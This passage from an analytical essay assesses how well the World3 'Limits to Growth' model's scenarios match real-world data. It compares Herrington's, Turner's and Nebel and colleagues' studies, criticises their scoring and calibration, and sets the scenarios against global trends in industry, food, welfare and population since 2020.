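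All of this assumes that one of the World3 scenarios is right. A fair test also needs a rival forecast from outside the model.

### Does World3 beat a straight line?

A forecast can do well simply because its subject is easy to forecast. Weather forecasters check whether their forecasts beat the rule that tomorrow will be like today. One objection to the 2021 study is that it includes no such comparison, and that extending existing trends would probably have worked at least as well.

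Population is the easiest variable to check. Meadows and colleagues put the world's population at 5.4 billion in 1991, growing by over 90 million a year. Adding 90 million a year gives 8.0 billion in 2020, when the actual population was about 7.8 billion. A similar projection can start from 1970, using the 3.6 billion people and 2.1% growth in the 1972 book. The percentages below are errors against the actual figure. The World3 errors come from Herrington's comparisons. The middle column shows the 1972 version and the right column shows World3-03.

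| Forecast for 2020 | With data from about 1970 | With data from about 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of people added each year | 7.4 billion (−5%) | 8.0 billion (+3%) |
| Same percentage growth each year | 10.2 billion (+31%) | 8.7 billion (+12%) |
| World3, BAU | −7% | −6% |
| World3, BAU2 | – | −5% |

The straight line is slightly closer to the data both times, and its advantage is clearer on the rate of change. The world added about 83 million people a year between 2015 and 2020. Compared with that, population grew 8% too fast in the line from 1991 and 25% to 52% too slowly in the four World3-03 scenarios.

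Choosing a straight line for comparison involves some hindsight. In 1972 the natural extrapolation was constant percentage growth, and World3's forecast was much more accurate than that, a real success that came from assuming families have fewer children as they become richer. But the straight line did as well as World3 without any theory of births, food or resources, so a good population forecast is not much evidence for the theory. The line's past accuracy doesn't make it reliable for later years either. Extended to 2100, it would reach 15 billion, a figure few people would believe just because the line was right about 2020.

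For pollution, an even cruder rule, which assumes no increase after 1990, comes closer than the model by the study's own measure of value. Measured by carbon dioxide, the model's pollution ended up about 65% too high. The actual excess over the 1900 level roughly doubled after 1990, so a forecast of no increase would have been about 50% too low.

Extrapolation misses turning points, so the best test of World3 is where it predicts one. The clearest cases so far are food per person and, in BAU, industrial output per person, but both were still rising, as a simple trend would have suggested. These misses matter more than their size implies because they are in the few places where the model's predictions had already diverged from the trend. A late downturn would make them less serious, but until one arrives they count against the model.

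### How generous was the scoring?

The 20% limit on value differences is very wide for population. Any forecast for 2020 between 6.2 and 9.4 billion would have passed, including every forecast from about 1990 in the table above. The stricter 50% limit on the rate of change would have ruled out constant percentage growth, which was adding people about two thirds too fast by the end. Herrington was therefore sensible to require both measures for her tally.

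Scaling many of the series to match the model in 1990 also makes a good fit easier. If the real series rises by less than a quarter after that year, a forecast of no change stays within 20% of it. The scaling also affects the NRMSD, the study's measure of fit over the whole period. One of the six gaps between model and data is zero by construction, so the NRMSD is about 9% smaller than it would be for the other five dates alone.

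Herrington had little choice but to scale series whose units differ from the model's. She argued in her thesis that the trend is what matters in such cases, so consistent data are more important than precise levels. This is reasonable, but it means a small value difference shows much less than it seems to.

Using several proxies for a variable also makes a chance match more likely. One proxy within range was enough to earn a point, so adding proxies can raise a scenario's score but never lower it. If each proxy had an even chance of passing and the results were independent, a variable with one proxy would pass half the time and a variable with four would pass 94% of the time. The real proxies are related, so the effect is smaller, but extra proxies still make a pass more likely. Herrington wrote that using several proxies never led to contradictory counts. That may be true of which scenario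 came closest, but proxies for the same variable did give conflicting results on whether it passed.

Pollution is the clearest case, because it counted toward the totals of all four scenarios only on the basis of the plastic data. If CO2 had been the only proxy, pollution would have counted for none of them, and the totals would have been 3 for BAU, 5 for BAU2, 6 for CT and 2 for SW. The ranking would stay the same, but BAU2, which supposedly depicts climate change, would lose its point for pollution, the variable that represents climate change in the model.

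In the Daily Friend, Vegter went further and called the use of carbon dioxide "rather dishonest", because it hides how much rich countries have reduced other kinds of pollution. The evidence doesn't support this charge. Herrington explained her choice and also reported plastic. Meadows and colleagues had already named greenhouse gases among the growing pollutants in 1992. Puelma Touzel (2023), in *Tutorial 1*, a lesson on World3 for climate students, notes that anyone building the model today would add greenhouse gases to its pollution variable. Herrington's choice also made the model look worse, which makes a dishonest motive unlikely.

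A separate problem with the tally is that a scenario gets one point whether it wins narrowly or by a wide margin. The table instead averages the sizes of the published value differences across eight variables, after averaging the proxies for each variable. It leaves out pollution and resources, for which the four scenarios have nearly the same published figures.

| | BAU | BAU2 | CT | SW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
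| Closest fits in the published tally | 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Average gap between model and data | 10.8% | 9.9% | 9.1% | 11.7% |

The order is the same, which supports Herrington's ranking. But a difference of 2.6 percentage points doesn't look decisive the way a tally of 7 against 3 does, especially when the data may be off by 10%.

Neither row shows the direction of the errors. The scenarios were too pessimistic about food, deaths, welfare and the footprint, but too optimistic about services and, judging by plastic, about pollution. Readers of the article have to work this out from the plus and minus signs, because the main text has no graphs comparing the data with the scenarios. Herrington put those graphs in the supplement and in her thesis, and later published one for the Human Development Index in the Club of Rome's *What a 50-year-old world model tells us about a way forward today*.

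Vegter also objected that *The Limits to Growth* had made so many projections that one was bound to fit. He is partly right, because one of the four scenarios will always come closest, so having a closest fit is no achievement in itself. However, the scenarios do not cover every possibility. In all four, industrial output per person stops growing in the first half of this century, so none would match if it were still growing strongly in 2050. His claim that the models were updated every five years to avoid being proven wrong is false, since only three versions were published in 32 years.

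### Do BAU and BAU2 share a resource curve?

The identical resource figures for BAU and BAU2 look like a mistake, since equal use should leave a larger fraction of a doubled stock.

The model's output shows how large the difference should be. In the BAU run in *Beyond the Limits*, 80% of the original resources remain in 1990, enough to last 110 years at that year's rate of use. Annual use is therefore 80 ÷ 110, or 0.73% of the original stock. By 2020, annual use has doubled to 1.45%, and the remaining resources would last only 30 years at that rate, so about 44% of the stock is left and 56% is gone. If the original stock were twice as large, the same total use would consume only 28% of it, leaving 72%.

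These figures come from the 1992 edition, but they should apply to the 2021 study because Herrington described the model she used as the recalibrated 1992 version with two variables added. BAU2, as set up in OpenModelica's *SystemDynamics.WorldDynamics.World3.Scenario_2*, does not make people use resources faster, so there is no reason to expect equal curves from that set-up either. The two curves should have been almost 30 percentage points apart by 2020.

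The figures printed for BAU very likely belong to BAU2. In the thesis, Herrington also tested the 1972 version of BAU, which has the single stock. Its fraction of resources left was 27% to 45% below the data, while the 2004 curve that the study used for both scenarios was between 15% below and 15% above the same data. The 1972 fraction was therefore about 64% of the shared curve's (0.55 ÷ 0.85 at one end, 0.73 ÷ 1.15 at the other), close to the 61% (44 ÷ 72) expected between a single and a doubled stock. CT and SW, which both start with the doubled stock, also have almost exactly the same value differences as the shared curve.

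With the correct curve, BAU's remaining resources would probably have been a quarter to a half below every data series, and BAU would have been using them up more than twice as fast as the real world. It would lose its point for resources, and its score would drop from 4 to 3, level with SW. BAU2 and CT would keep their scores of 6 and 7. The mistake therefore made BAU seem to fit the data better than it did, and correcting it strengthens Herrington's finding that the world was no longer following that scenario.

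It also means we can use the data to distinguish a collapse caused by depletion of the original resource stock from the alternatives. Herrington gave resources as an example of a variable on which the scenarios had not yet diverged, but BAU had already diverged widely from the others. BAU2 and CT remain as hard to tell apart as before.

This gives some support to Vegter's argument in the Daily Friend that the move from BAU to BAU2 was a major blow to the theory that resource depletion drives collapse. The move counts against the timetable and the size of the resource stock assumed in 1972. It does not show that depletion can never matter, and BAU2 still reaches collapse by a different route. But in 2014 the good fit of a depletion scenario seemed to support a coming collapse, and in 2021 the good fit of a pollution scenario did. If a good fit by either scenario would have counted as confirmation,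 then a good fit is only weak evidence that collapse is coming.

### What can defenders of the study reply?

Herrington wrote that her measures test World3 "not for point predictions, but as an analysis tool for general global dynamics". This is a good answer to the complaint that a variable was 12% off, but it helps less with the question of collapse, because the general behaviour that makes World3 interesting is overshoot followed by decline, and until 2019 the data mostly showed growth. The article also forecasts roughly when growth would halt, "within the next decade or so".

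Herrington's own article includes the critics' main objection, the scenarios' lack of divergence before 2020. In her thesis, she called her results preliminary and wrote that any of the four scenarios could still become the closest fit, even in the short term, so reading the study as proof of collapse contradicts what she wrote.

Another reply is that the comparison was a real test of World3. The model was last recalibrated to 1990, so for most variables the comparison covers almost three decades of data that could not have been used to tune it. If the data had been far from every scenario, critics would rightly have said that the model had failed, so it is fair to give the model some credit for a good fit.

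A good fit may still raise confidence in World3 less than a bad fit would have lowered it. Suppose someone gives the model a 20% chance of being roughly right about limits. If it is right, it has an 80% chance of fitting the data well up to 2019. If it is wrong about limits but right about ordinary growth, it has a 60% chance. Seeing a good fit then raises the 20% to 25%, while a bad fit would have lowered it to 11%. These inputs are illustrative, but the same asymmetry holds whenever a model that is wrong about the future would probably have matched the past anyway.

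Herrington complained in her thesis that none of the critics she discussed had published a comparison of World3 with recent data, although that would be an obvious way to show the model was inadequate. The complaint is fair, and most of the calculations above would have been impossible without her tables, but the lack of a better test does not make hers stronger.

Some modellers think that matching curves is the wrong test. Puelma Touzel tells students that World3 is "almost certainly not predictive" but still useful for thinking about how population, industry and pollution interact. Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* that people often give long-range projections from energy-planning models more authority than the evidence supports. They say modellers should instead work out why a model behaves as it does,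 state the cause in real-world terms, and let others try to disprove it. For World3, that would mean checking whether mines and wells are taking a growing share of the world's capital, or whether lasting pollution is reducing harvests.

Herrington began such a test by using data on education and health spending to look for a shift of resources away from services. A finding about that shift would be informative even if every curve in the 2004 book were slightly off. In her tally, however, she counted it only as part of a single point for services, which she gave to BAU because its curve was the closest.

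## What did other comparisons of the model with data find?

Like Herrington, Graham Turner (in 2008, 2012 and 2014) and Nebel and colleagues (in 2023) found that World3's growth phase resembles the data. Unlike her, they found that the business as usual (BAU) scenario fit best, though Nebel and colleagues found this only by a narrow margin. Turner thought that oil depletion could start a decline in about 2015, but industrial output per person was still rising at the end of that decade. Nebel and colleagues' adjusted version of the model predicts a resource collapse between 2024 and 2030, but several of the numbers behind that prediction are implausible.

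### Why Turner found that business as usual fitted best

Turner compared the 1972 version of World3 with data for 1970 to 2000, which the original modellers could not have used. He scaled most series to match the model in 1970. He measured services by electricity consumption and literacy, and pollution by carbon dioxide above 300 parts per million. He gave the model's critics the benefit of the doubt by assuming that metals would never run short, and measured only energy resources. His low estimate of the original energy stock was 60,000 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules), and his high estimate, which was mostly coal, was 150,000.

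The table shows the percentage by which each scenario differed from the data in 2000. A positive figure means the model's value was too high.

| Variable | BAU | CT | SW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0 | 0 | −25 |
| Birth rate | 15 | 5 | −30 |
| Death rate | 40 | −10 | 0 |
| Food per person | −5 | 100 | 25 |
| Industrial output per person | 5 | 35 | 10 |
| Services per person | −5 to 30 | 35 to 80 | 45 to 90 |
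| Pollution | 15 | −55 | −55 |
| Resources remaining | −25 to −5 | 0 to 30 | −10 to 20 |

BAU also matched the data best on rates of change. It was within Turner's 50% limit for population, births, food, industrial output and some of the services data, but not for deaths, pollution or resources. CT was fully within the limit only for population and births, and SW was not fully within it for any variable.

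BAU clearly fit the data best, but the alternatives were weak. The 1972 versions of CT and SW assume that the world adopts sweeping new technologies or policies in 1975. It did not, so scenarios with twice the real food supply per person or less than half the real pollution were bound to fit poorly. Turner acknowledged that he was testing the scenarios as much as the model.

Turner did not include the 1972 run with doubled resources, the forerunner of BAU2, but its fit can be estimated from his figures. BAU had about 70% of its resources left in 2000. With twice the stock, the same consumption would have left about 85%, which is within the range of 76% to 91% that Turner calculated from his low and high estimates. The other variables would have been the same, because extraction costs in the model stay flat until only 60% of resources remain. The doubled-resources run, which ends in a pollution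 collapse, would therefore have fitted Turner's data slightly better than BAU, which ends in resource depletion.

Turner argued that a fundamental flaw in one part of World3 would spread through its many connections and cause visible errors elsewhere. Some flaws would do this, but others cancel each other out. BAU got the population right even though it overestimated both births and deaths, as Turner himself pointed out. An error in the extraction-cost curve would also not have been visible in 2000, because costs had not yet begun to rise.

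### Turner's case that oil would start the decline

Turner (2012), in *On the Cusp of Global Collapse?*, again found that the data followed BAU. He argued that in that scenario, diverting energy and capital into obtaining oil was a greater problem than climate change because it led to collapse by about 2015. Turner (2014), in *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, repeated much of the 2012 article and added new material.

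The newer data ran to 2010, but the population figures after 2005 were forecasts, and the industrial series stopped in 2007, before the worst of the financial crisis. Turner compared the curves by eye and did not recalculate his statistics, because he expected them to change little. He saw that growth in industrial output per person was slowing, which was consistent with an approaching peak, but the peak itself was a model projection.

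In 2008, Turner had described the same standard run as collapsing around the middle of the century. He now dated the start of the collapse to the first fall in industrial output per person, in about 2015, with population falling from about 2030. The 2015 date was hard to reconcile with his earlier resource data. Extrapolating even the low estimate, he had found that extraction would not begin to take noticeably more capital until about 2030.

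To show that the cause of the collapse was already at work, Turner used the energy return on investment (EROI), the energy that an industry produces for each unit of energy it spends on production. If mining and drilling equipment uses about as much energy per unit of capital as other equipment, then

share of capital used to obtain resources ≈ energy used to obtain energy ÷ total energy consumed ≈ 1 ÷ EROI

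Estimates for oil ranged from 10 to 20, which gives a share of 5% to 10%. World3 assumes a share of 10% when half the resources are left, and Turner thought the world had used about half of its conventional oil. He concluded that the mechanism behind the collapse was visible in real data.

Turner had confirmed only the gentle start of the curve. In the earlier worked example of the resource collapse, industry still grows comfortably with 10% of its capital diverted and stops growing at about 39%. By Turner's formula, a 39% diversion corresponds to an EROI of about 2.6, far below his estimates. He also defined the resource differently in the two tests. Half of conventional oil may have been gone, but his comparison with BAU also counted unconventional oil and gas, nuclear fuel and at least some coal. People had used no more than a quarter of that broader resource by 2000.

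Turner considered whether fracking and other new methods could prevent the collapse. He argued that large deposits would not help if companies could not extract them fast enough or needed too much machinery and energy to do so. He then ran World3 with extraction costs held near their current level until about a tenth of the resources remained. Growth paused briefly around 2015 and resumed, but output dropped sharply at about 2030, and population fell from about 2035, faster than in BAU. Turner emphasised that cheaper extraction only delayed the collapse and made it steeper. The run also shows that the 2015 date depended on the curve relating extraction costs to remaining resources, which is uncertain.

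Turner also asked whether the 2008 financial crisis was an early sign of collapse. Rising oil prices had pushed up food prices and strained household budgets, which might explain why so many people defaulted on their mortgages at once. But he accepted that the main direct cause was excessive debt, and World3 has no financial system. If ordinary financial causes explain the recession, it adds little support to BAU.

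In *Is global collapse imminent?*, a blog post first published in 2014, the economist Quiggin (2015) called the 2015 date "a pretty big call" when it was less than four months away. Turner had been more cautious at the end of his paper, writing that the early stages of collapse could occur within a decade or might already be under way. But the downturn in industrial output that he had highlighted did not happen on time.

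### Fitting the model to newer data

Turner and Herrington measured how far existing scenarios were from the data. Other researchers have instead recalibrated World3 and looked at which parameters had to change.

Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Global Systems Today*, recalibrated World3-03 to data for 1995 to 2012. They found that the world had spent more on pollution control, food productivity and services than BAU2 assumes. This gives some support to CT, whereas Turner's last paper, a year earlier, had found that BAU was clearly the closest fit. The evidence is indirect, because they inferred the spending from the parameter values that made the model match the data rather than measuring it, and another combination of changes might have matched as well.

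Nebel and colleagues used a computer to search many more possibilities. They started with PyWorld3, a version of the model in Python. According to *The World3 model revisited in Python*, it follows the 1974 technical report, which differs slightly from the version behind the 1972 book. Nebel and colleagues updated the program to World3-03 and chose 35 parameters for the computer to vary, excluding values known from observation, such as the population in 1900.

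The computer tried a grid of settings for each parameter, at first between 50% and 150% of its starting value, while holding the others fixed. It kept the set of parameters with the lowest total error and began another round from there, searching more finely around the best values. If the best value lay at the edge of the range, it widened the range. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 rounds. Changing one parameter at a time can miss an improvement that requires changing two together, and Nebel and colleagues accepted that a better set might exist.

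They measured the error with the NRMSD, as Turner and Herrington had, but calculated it from yearly values, over the last 50 years for most series and 30 for services. They compared population, welfare and the ecological footprint directly. For the other five series, they compared yearly growth rates because the units or levels differed. If output rose from 100 to 103 in a year, for example, they used the growth rate of 3%. They also smoothed these five series to remove short-term swings.

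### What the 2023 recalibration found

The total error is a weighted average of the eight separate errors. Nebel and colleagues gave higher weights to the data they considered more accurate.

| Series | Weight | Compared by | BAU | BAU2 | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1 | Level | 0.021 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| Human welfare | 0.7 | Level | 0.089 | 0.112 | 0.178 |
| Ecological footprint | 0.7 | Level | 0.462 | 0.334 | 0.343 |
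| Food per person | 0.7 | Growth | 1.059 | 0.991 | 1.108 |
| Industrial output | 0.5 | Growth | 0.806 | 1.546 | 0.474 |
| Pollution (CO2) | 0.5 | Growth | 0.675 | 0.387 | 0.337 |
| Services (Education Index) | 0.5 | Growth | 0.929 | 1.010 | 0.619 |
| Resources (fossil fuel use) | 0.5 | Growth | 0.703 | 0.873 | 0.757 |
| **Published total** | | | **0.3318** | **0.3474** | **0.2719** |

The recalibration lowers BAU's total error by 18%. (The printed weights and errors give slightly higher totals of 0.338, 0.367 and 0.281, in the same order.) Most of the improvement comes from industrial output, pollution and services. For food and welfare, the recalibrated model fits worse than either original scenario, and its error for welfare is twice that of BAU. Its error for food is above 1, so its growth rates were typically off by more than the average actual growth rate. If actual growth were steady,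 a forecast that food per person never changes would do about as well.

In the recalibrated run, resource depletion still causes a collapse, between 2024 and 2030. Food and industrial output both peak higher than in BAU, but food peaks a few years later and industrial output somewhat earlier. The initial stock of resources is 30% larger. In the arithmetic used earlier, with consumption growing at 4% a year, that delays the end of industrial growth by only about six years. Pollution peaks about 50 years later than in BAU, though the article is inconsistent about whether the peak is higher or lower.

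Nebel and colleagues warned that "the accuracy of the timing of the peak cannot be relied upon", because the data are poorest for resources and pollution, the two possible causes of collapse. They were therefore also not certain that resource depletion would be the cause. They considered the model valid only while its curves are rising, because people would reorganise the economy in a real collapse, whereas World3 keeps its rules fixed. They drew no conclusions from the curves after the peak for this reason.

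They repeated the search with other weights and other starting values for resources, and every run still overshot and collapsed. The estimated size of the resource stock varied more. A search starting from BAU's stock settled slightly below it, while one starting from twice that amount settled between BAU and BAU2, with a slightly lower total error. The data therefore do not establish the size of the world's initial resource stock, which largely determines when a depletion collapse occurs.

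Nebel and colleagues also defended their choice of weights by noting that two alternatives gave a higher total error. This doesn't justify their choice, because the total rises when poorly fitting series get more weight, even if the fit of each series is unchanged.

### Are the recalibrated numbers realistic?

The search changed 21 of the 35 parameters. The table lists some of the most important changes.

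| Parameter | Listed default | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime of industrial capital | 2 years | 15.2 years |
| Delay before pollution does damage | 20 years | 116 years |
| Delay before health services take effect | 20 years | 38 years |
| Labour force as a fraction of people aged 15–64 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| Potential farmland | 3.2 billion hectares | 4.2 billion hectares |
| Original resources | 1.0 trillion units | 1.3 trillion units |
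| Time to convert land for cities and industry | 10 years | 0.5 years |

The largest reported change, a 662% increase in the lifetime of industrial capital, is mostly a return to the standard value. Wolfram's *S_Avg_Life_Ind_Cap* gives the standard lifetime as 14 years and cites the page of the 1974 technical report that describes it. The increase is 9% when measured from 14 years.

With a lifetime of 2 years, industrial capital in World3 would shrink even if industry reinvested everything it made, because half the capital would wear out each year and industry produces at most a third of its capital's value in that time. Yet Nebel and colleagues' BAU curve grows normally, and they wrote that the parameters of the capital sector had changed little. The 2 is almost certainly a mistake, either in the table or in the value from which the search began. It may belong to farm inputs such as fertiliser,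 which have a standard lifetime of 2 years in Wolfram's *S_Avg_Life_Agr_Inp*.

The labour figure is implausible in a different way. In the equations that WorldDynamics lists, the labour force is the number of people aged 15 to 64 multiplied by this fraction, so a value of 1.02 makes the labour force 2% larger than the working-age population. The effect may be small, because the fraction matters only when there are more jobs than workers. But it shows that the search could improve the fit with values that make little sense.

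The pollution delay matters much more. With a delay of 116 years (the article's text gives 111.8), pollution released in 1970 would on average start to do damage in 2086, so depletion is almost guaranteed to end growth before pollution can. The search probably lengthened the delay because a longer delay slows the growth of pollution in the model and brings it closer to the CO2 data. Nebel and colleagues suggested that their use of CO2 might explain the shifted pollution curve. Real CO2 mixes through the atmosphere within a few years, although its effects on the climate take longer, so the fitted delay is not evidence that pollution takes a century to cause harm.

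Because of these problems, the dates of 2024 to 2030 and the choice of depletion over pollution have weaker support than the lower total error suggests, though the problems don't make a collapse less likely. Nebel and colleagues also used all their data for the fit, so they had none left to test whether the adjusted model forecasts better than the old one.

### Why the studies favour different scenarios

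| Study | Model version | Data | Scenarios compared | Closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner (2008) | 1972 | 1970–2000 | BAU, CT, SW | BAU |
| Turner (2014) | 1972 | 1970–2010 | BAU, CT, SW | BAU |
| Herrington | World3-03 | 1990 to the late 2010s | BAU, BAU2, CT, SW | CT and BAU2 |
| Nebel and colleagues | World3-03 | Last 50 years | BAU, BAU2 | BAU, narrowly |

Only Herrington tested BAU, BAU2 and CT together. Turner did not include BAU2, and Nebel and colleagues did not include CT, so neither study could have found its missing scenario the closest to the data.

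The model version also matters, especially for CT. The newer CT adopts its technologies gradually, so it stays much closer to the data. But BAU was no longer clearly the best fit even when Herrington repeated her comparison using the 1972 version, so newer data and different proxies, such as those for services, must account for some of the change.

Turner and Herrington measured resources by estimating how much fuel was left in the ground. Those estimates are uncertain, so Nebel and colleagues compared the growth of fuel consumption instead. Their test therefore gives little direct evidence of the size of the resource stock, which is the main difference between BAU and BAU2.

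Their measure also gives growth rates a large influence. If real output grows by 2% in a year and modelled output by 3%, the levels differ by about 1% at the end of that year, but the growth rates differ by 50%. The five series compared by growth make up more than four fifths of each total. Population has the highest weight but makes up less than 1%.

BAU's lead over BAU2 comes entirely from industrial output. Without that series, BAU2 would have the lower weighted average error, at 0.309 compared with 0.329 for BAU. Herrington, by contrast, found that BAU2 fitted the industry data better than BAU did.

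The gap that Nebel and colleagues reported is also hard to reconcile with the model. BAU and BAU2 should have the same industrial output until about 2011, when extraction costs begin to rise in BAU. A difference in only the last decade would have to be enormous to double the error over 50 years. Pollution should differ even less, because emissions take 20 years to have an effect, and Herrington's figures for the two scenarios were almost equal. Yet the reported errors are 0.675 and 0.387. Nebel and colleagues described BAU2 as including recycling technology, so their run may have differed from the usual one in more than its resources. Until someone explains the gap, their narrow result for BAU is a weak reason to prefer BAU to BAU2.

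*Calibration and Optimal-Policy Search in World3* (Costa-Alves, Gourdain and Gallard, 2026) combines calibration with a computer search for the policy that best meets a stated objective. Earlier modellers had mostly compared a few policies by hand. The search can find better policies within World3, but it assumes the model's rules, including the extraction costs and pollution delays on which these studies disagree.

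## Has the world turned down since 2020?

The official figures available in December 2026 show no general downturn. Industrial output and food supply per person are above their 2019 levels, and population is still growing. Human welfare, the main weak spot, fell during the pandemic, recovered, and then almost stopped improving. These figures are strong evidence against BAU's timetable, in which industry should have stalled by now, but they barely help distinguish BAU2 from CT.

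Herrington expected the four scenarios to differ much more after 2020 than before, so the years since then are a better test than the ones she studied. The scenario columns below are based on her rates of change for the 2010s and the turning dates given earlier, so they show the direction of each change but not its size.

| Variable | Latest figure | Change since 2019 | BAU | BAU2 | CT | SW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
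| Industrial output per person | $1,936 of manufacturing (2015 prices), a record | Up | Level, then falling | Rising | Rising | Level |
| Food per person | Just under 3,000 calories a day (2022) | Slightly up | Falling | Falling | Falling | Falling, recovers later |
| Human welfare | HDI up by 0.001 in 2025 | Up, after a fall in 2020–2021 | Falling | Rising slowly | Rising slowly | Rising slowly |
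| Population | 8.2 billion (2024) | Up | Near its peak of just over 7 billion | Rising | Rising towards 8 billion | Rising towards 8 billion |
| Births and deaths per 1,000 people | About 16 and 8 | Births down, deaths little changed after a jump in 2020–2021 | Equal by about 2030 | Equal by about 2040 | Gap closes gradually | Gap closes gradually |
| Fossil fuels | Record use in 2024 | Up by a few percent | Stock shrinking | Stock shrinking | Stock shrinking | Stock shrinking |
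| CO2 in the air | About 424 parts per million (2024) | Up from about 410 | Pollution rising | Pollution rising | Pollution rising | Pollution rising |

### Industry and food

World manufacturing grew by 2.9% in 2024, according to UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency. Population grew by about 0.9% that year, so manufacturing per person grew by roughly 2%. It reached a record $1,936 per person, according to a 2025 UNIDO report summarised in SUFE Academic Newsletter's *New Report Tracks Advances and Gaps in Industry-Related SDG 9 Targets*.

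World industrial production kept growing in 2026, rising 0.5% in the first quarter, more than twice as fast as population, according to the International Monetary Fund data brief *Global Industrial Production Picked Up in 2026Q1* (Gweder and Silungwe, 2026). Almost all of the increase came from emerging and developing economies. The second quarter was the strongest for manufacturers since 2021, according to company surveys in S&P Global's *Global PMI shows sustained manufacturing growth surge, but future optimism fades* (2026). But the surveyed companies had become less optimistic and were employing fewer people.

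In BAU, output per person had almost stopped growing by the late 2010s. Nebel and colleagues, whose recalibrated run resembles BAU, thought in 2023 that industry had about reached its peak, but they acknowledged that the data showed only slower growth. Three years later, there is still no turning point. A decline could begin before 2030, as it does in BAU, but it would start from a higher level and after a decade of growth that the scenario doesn't include.

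All four scenarios are still wrong about food. They showed food supply per person falling by the mid-2010s, but the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) put the actual supply at just under 3,000 calories a day in 2022, slightly more than in 2019.

Hunger depends on who gets the food as well as on how much there is. Herrington pointed to the growing number of undernourished people as a possible sign of the modelled decline. Carbon Brief's *UN report* shows that this number rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, but it has since fallen. UN News' *Global hunger declines again but progress remains uneven across regions* (2026) puts the share of people facing hunger at 8.6% in 2022, 8.1% in 2024 and 7.8%, or about 645 million people, in 2025. Food insecurity, a broader measure, is still worse than before the pandemic.

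The improvement in hunger is small compared with the uncertainty. The European Commission's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026* (2026) estimates that between 608 and 696 million people were hungry in 2025. The total for 2022 was about 688 million. It is safer to say that hunger has stopped rising than that it is steadily falling. Either way, the hunger figures no longer support the claim that a food decline began in the 2010s.

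### Did the pandemic losses reverse?

Nebel and colleagues saw early signs of a downturn in the figures for 2019 to 2021. The HDI began to fall after 2019 and the Education Index in 2021, and the world's death rate rose in 2020 for the first time since 1964. They connected these changes with the industrial peak in their model run. But the pandemic is the obvious explanation for all of them, and Nebel and colleagues wrote that World3 cannot reproduce such short events.

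In the UN's 2024 estimates, the death rate rose from about 7.5 per 1,000 people in 2019 to almost 9 in 2021, then fell below 8 by 2023. A slow rise in later years would not be a sign of collapse either, because an ageing population has a higher death rate even if people at every age are getting healthier. Life expectancy is a better indicator of collapse.

The HDI also recovered from a steep fall in 2020 and 2021. It reached a new high in 2023, according to Global Issues' *‘Record high’ in UN development index masks stark disparities* (2024), though half of the world's poorest countries were still below their pre-pandemic levels. Kazakhstan, one of the countries that did recover, scored 0.826 in 2020, 0.816 in 2021 and 0.837 in 2023 in UNDP's *Human Development Index trends, 1990–2023* (2025).

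Dips like this make Herrington's rate-of-change measure hard to use for the early 2020s, because it depends only on the first and last years. Kazakhstan's score rose by more than 0.010 a year measured from 2021, but by less than 0.004 a year measured from 2020. A new comparison would have to measure from 2019, or wait for a five-year period that starts and ends outside the pandemic.

### Why has human welfare almost stopped improving?

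The recovery did not restore the old rate of progress. In May 2025, UNDP's *Human Development progress slows to a 35-year low* reported that projections for 2024 showed the HDI stalling in every region. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* puts the rise in 2025 at just 0.001, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. Outside the pandemic years, that is the slowest progress since the index began. At this pace, the world will reach "very high" human development in about 2060 instead of 2030.

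The recent slowdown in welfare growth is the best new evidence for the scenarios. In the late 2010s, welfare was rising in BAU2 at 38% of the real-world pace, in CT at 60% and in SW at 33%, while in BAU it was falling. If the real-world pace was 0.005 a year, welfare was rising by about 0.002 a year in BAU2 and SW and 0.003 in CT, and falling by about 0.003 in BAU. The recent real-world figure of 0.001 is closer to BAU2, CT and SW than to the old trend. A straight line through the earlier data matched population as well as World3 did, but it would have missed the slowdown in welfare.

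It is slightly closer to BAU2 than to CT, but a single year can't support a distinction that fine. The cause matters more. In World3, welfare stops rising because industry or food production falters, and neither has faltered in the world as a whole. UNDP's *Global Human Development Progress Derailed, UN Development Programme warns* instead reports that conflict, food insecurity and climate volatility have weakened societies' ability to recover. World3 doesn't model war, but the pollution in BAU2 roughly represents climate damage.

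The poorest countries have lost the most. Every developing region is below its pre-2020 path, and the projected shortfall in the least developed countries is about 2.5 times that in the rich countries of the OECD. The number of people in multidimensional poverty, a measure based on health, schooling and living conditions rather than income, has risen for the first time since measurement began in 2010. Countries with a low HDI also tend to be more exposed to heat, drought, floods and storms. This pattern resembles Herrington's guess that the rich might live through something like CT and the poor through something like BAU2. However, wars and debt could produce much the same pattern, and the HDI does not show which explanation is correct.

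### When will population peak?

The world had 8.2 billion people in 2024. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100, and the UN Population Division still listed this projection as its latest in October 2026. The projected peak is more than fifty years later than BAU's and about 3 billion people higher. It is more than forty years later than the likely peak in BAU2.

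The 2030 population peak in the BAU scenario now looks close to impossible without a catastrophe. Population peaks when deaths catch up with births, and the world has about 132 million births and 62 million deaths a year. Even in 2021, the worst year of the pandemic, births outnumbered deaths by almost two to one. For population to peak in 2030, the whole gap between births and deaths would have to close within about four years.

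The scenarios' peak population sizes have also proved wrong. The world's population is growing by about 70 million a year and is about 8.3 billion in 2026. That is above the level at which population settles in CT and SW, and at the top of the range estimated earlier for BAU2. The scenarios therefore can't be used to forecast population. A larger population does not make the limits in World3 less real, though, and a defender could say that it makes the overshoot worse.

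The UN's population projection may itself be too high. Its figure for 2100 is 700 million lower than it was a decade earlier, and John Wilmoth of the UN put the chance of a peak within this century at about 80%, according to IntelliNews' *World population set to peak decades sooner than previously projected*. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, two economists in the United States, expect a much earlier peak, of 9.0 billion in 2056. Their August 2026 study is described in a Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). They estimate that women now have about 2.2 children each or fewer, which may already be too few to replace the present generation. Population would still grow for thirty years because so many people are young.

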